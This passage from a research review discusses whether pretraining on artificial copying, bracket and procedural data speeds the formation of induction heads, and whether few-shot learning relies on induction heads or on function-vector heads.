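| Random numbers | 3.798 | 3.409 |

The copy language made the model somewhat better at copying but no better at predicting web text. Web-text loss was slightly higher than with no first phase, but by less than the spread between runs. This agrees with Sabry and Belz's main conclusion, and the comparison avoids one of their problems because all the models in the table received the same amount of web text after the first phase.

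Surprisingly, crossing brackets improved copying more than the copy language did, even though the bracket data contain no copied strings. Hu and colleagues argue that a first phase helps most if its language has a hierarchical structure and if transformers can learn a rule for it that also works on longer strings. According to their analysis, the copy language has neither property. The theory that Veitsman and colleagues use leads to a similar conclusion and suggests a reason. If a token occurs several times in a string, matching that token alone doesn't show which occurrence to copy from. A string in the copy language draws on only 128 different tokens, so repeats are common in long strings. Sabry and Belz's exercises drew 20 tokens from almost the whole vocabulary and rarely contained a repeat, so this difficulty can't explain their results.

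Hu and colleagues also checked whether the model reused what it had learned from crossing brackets. They found the half of its attention heads that mattered most for the brackets, then trained the whole model on web text. Afterwards, the model did much better with only that half than with the other half or with randomly chosen heads. They did not score these heads for induction, so it is unclear whether any copied by matching tokens.

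Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, came closer to isolating the copying mechanism. They first trained two-layer transformers on the output of simple algorithms, such as copying a sequence, sorting it or removing its duplicates. They then trained the models on a recall task with 30 pairs of tokens, in which the model sees the first token of one pair again and must give the second. An induction head would solve this task. Accuracy was about 11% without the first phase and 98% when the first phase used nested brackets.

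Recall depended on which weights the model carried over. After training on removing duplicates, recall was 19% if the network kept all its weights, but 89% if it kept the attention weights and reset the rest. For plain copying, keeping only the attention weights improved recall by 80 percentage points over keeping all the weights. The artificial data had therefore taught the attention layers something useful but left the MLP layers in a state that hindered recall. This suggests another possible reason for Sabry and Belz's results, since their exercises trained all the weights alongside natural text.

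For larger models, Jiang and colleagues found that attention weights helped most when the later training data was program code, while MLP weights helped most when it was ordinary prose. Better copying plausibly accounts for part of the benefit for code, but it can't explain why MLP weights helped with prose.

The order of training may matter too. Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, trained models on an artificial memory task before, during or after training on natural text. The task improved question answering most when it came first, less when it came partway through, and not at all when it came last. They didn't measure copying or induction heads. If copying data behave the same way, Sabry and Belz might have got better results by putting all their exercises at the start, but the copy-language result shows that starting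 with them wouldn't be enough to improve language modelling.

### Varied tasks and the plateau before learning

A curriculum can also speed up in-context learning without adding copying data. In *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on lists of input-output pairs from unknown mathematical functions. Each list used a different function, and the model had to work it out from the earlier pairs to predict the next output. Models trained on a single family of functions made almost no progress for thousands of steps and then improved quickly. Training on several families at once shortened this plateau. The table shows the plateau's length in training steps.

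| Family of functions | Trained alone | Average with one other family | With all six families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 35,600 | 13,800 | 1,900 |
| Linear, using only three inputs | 33,800 | 17,500 | 1,900 |
| Quadratic | 17,100 | 9,900 | 2,400 |
| Product of two hidden inputs | over 1,000,000 | 26,500 | 2,300 |

Each step used the same total number of examples regardless of the number of families. A model trained on six families therefore left the plateau on linear functions after seeing less than a hundredth as many linear examples as a model trained only on linear functions needed.

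During the plateau, the models recognised which family a list came from but ignored the particular function and gave the best guess for the whole family. Kim and colleagues think all the families require some shared ability and that varied tasks make it easier to learn. In support of this, a model that had just left the plateau on one family usually learned another quickly.

An induction head is an obvious candidate for the shared ability. To test this, Kim and colleagues first trained models on a retrieval task that an induction head solves, in which the last input repeats an earlier one and the model must give the same output as before. This training did not significantly shorten the plateaus on the mathematical tasks. Those tasks rarely or never repeat an input, so there may be nothing useful to copy, and the result is limited evidence about language. It does show that a long plateau followed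 by sudden progress is not enough to conclude that an induction head has formed.

One task did not benefit from variety. It used strings from random automata, which are simple rule-based generators somewhat like the Markov chains described earlier. Mixing it with the mathematical tasks shortened their plateaus but not its own. This task probably resembles text more than the others do, so varied training may not speed up the formation of induction heads in language models in the same way.

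### How documents share a context

Developers can also change how much repetition a model is trained on without writing new data. They usually join pretraining documents end to end and cut the result into fixed-length sequences. Shinnick and colleagues used 2,048-token sequences and let the model attend from one document to another. If a court ruling follows a recipe in the same sequence, the recipe does little to help predict the ruling, and few distinctive pairs of tokens appear in both.

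Zhao and colleagues found in *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (2024) that performance improved when they stopped the model from attending to earlier, unrelated documents. Placing related documents together also helped, and improved in-context learning by 11.6%. Related documents share names and phrases, so this probably gave the models more to copy. It also gave them other relevant information, so the overall gain in accuracy doesn't show how much copying contributed. Scoring the induction heads of models trained on the same documents in different groupings would be a fairly easy way to find out.

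### Whether few-shot learning depends on induction heads

Adding copying data makes the most sense if few-shot learning depends on induction heads. Crosbie and Shutova (2025) argue in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-Context Learning* that it does. They disabled a small share of the highest-scoring induction heads in two language models, with 8 and 20 billion parameters. Performance on abstract pattern tasks fell by up to about 32%. On ordinary language tasks, the models benefited much less from examples in the prompt.

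In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, however, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found that few-shot accuracy depended mainly on function-vector heads rather than induction heads, especially in the larger of the 12 models they studied. Function-vector heads pass on a representation of the task that the examples demonstrate. Suppose a prompt gives "hot – cold", "up – down" and then "big". An induction head has no earlier "big" to match, but a function-vector head can signal that the task is to give the opposite.

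Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. Abstract pattern tasks reward matching and copying, so disabling induction heads should hurt performance on them most. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training. A head that still does some of both jobs can have a high induction score, and disabling it would remove more than copying.

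The same ambiguity affects Sabry and Belz's results. They used 19 small tasks from the research that introduced function vectors and selected heads by induction score alone, so when accuracy fell by 19.5%, the model may have lost copying, task information or both. Yin and Steinhardt controlled for this overlap by disabling each kind of head while sparing those that also ranked highly as the other kind. This makes their evidence about typical few-shot tasks more convincing, but it doesn't contradict the evidence that induction heads matter when the answer has to be copied from the prompt.

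Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction heads serve as a stepping stone to function-vector heads. If so, data that speed up induction heads could help few-shot learning later, even if the finished model no longer relies on copying. The poor few-shot results at 1 billion parameters don't support this idea, but they don't test it fairly either, because most of the exercises probably came after induction heads had begun to form. A better test would add copying data only before that point and then track both kinds of head for the rest of training.
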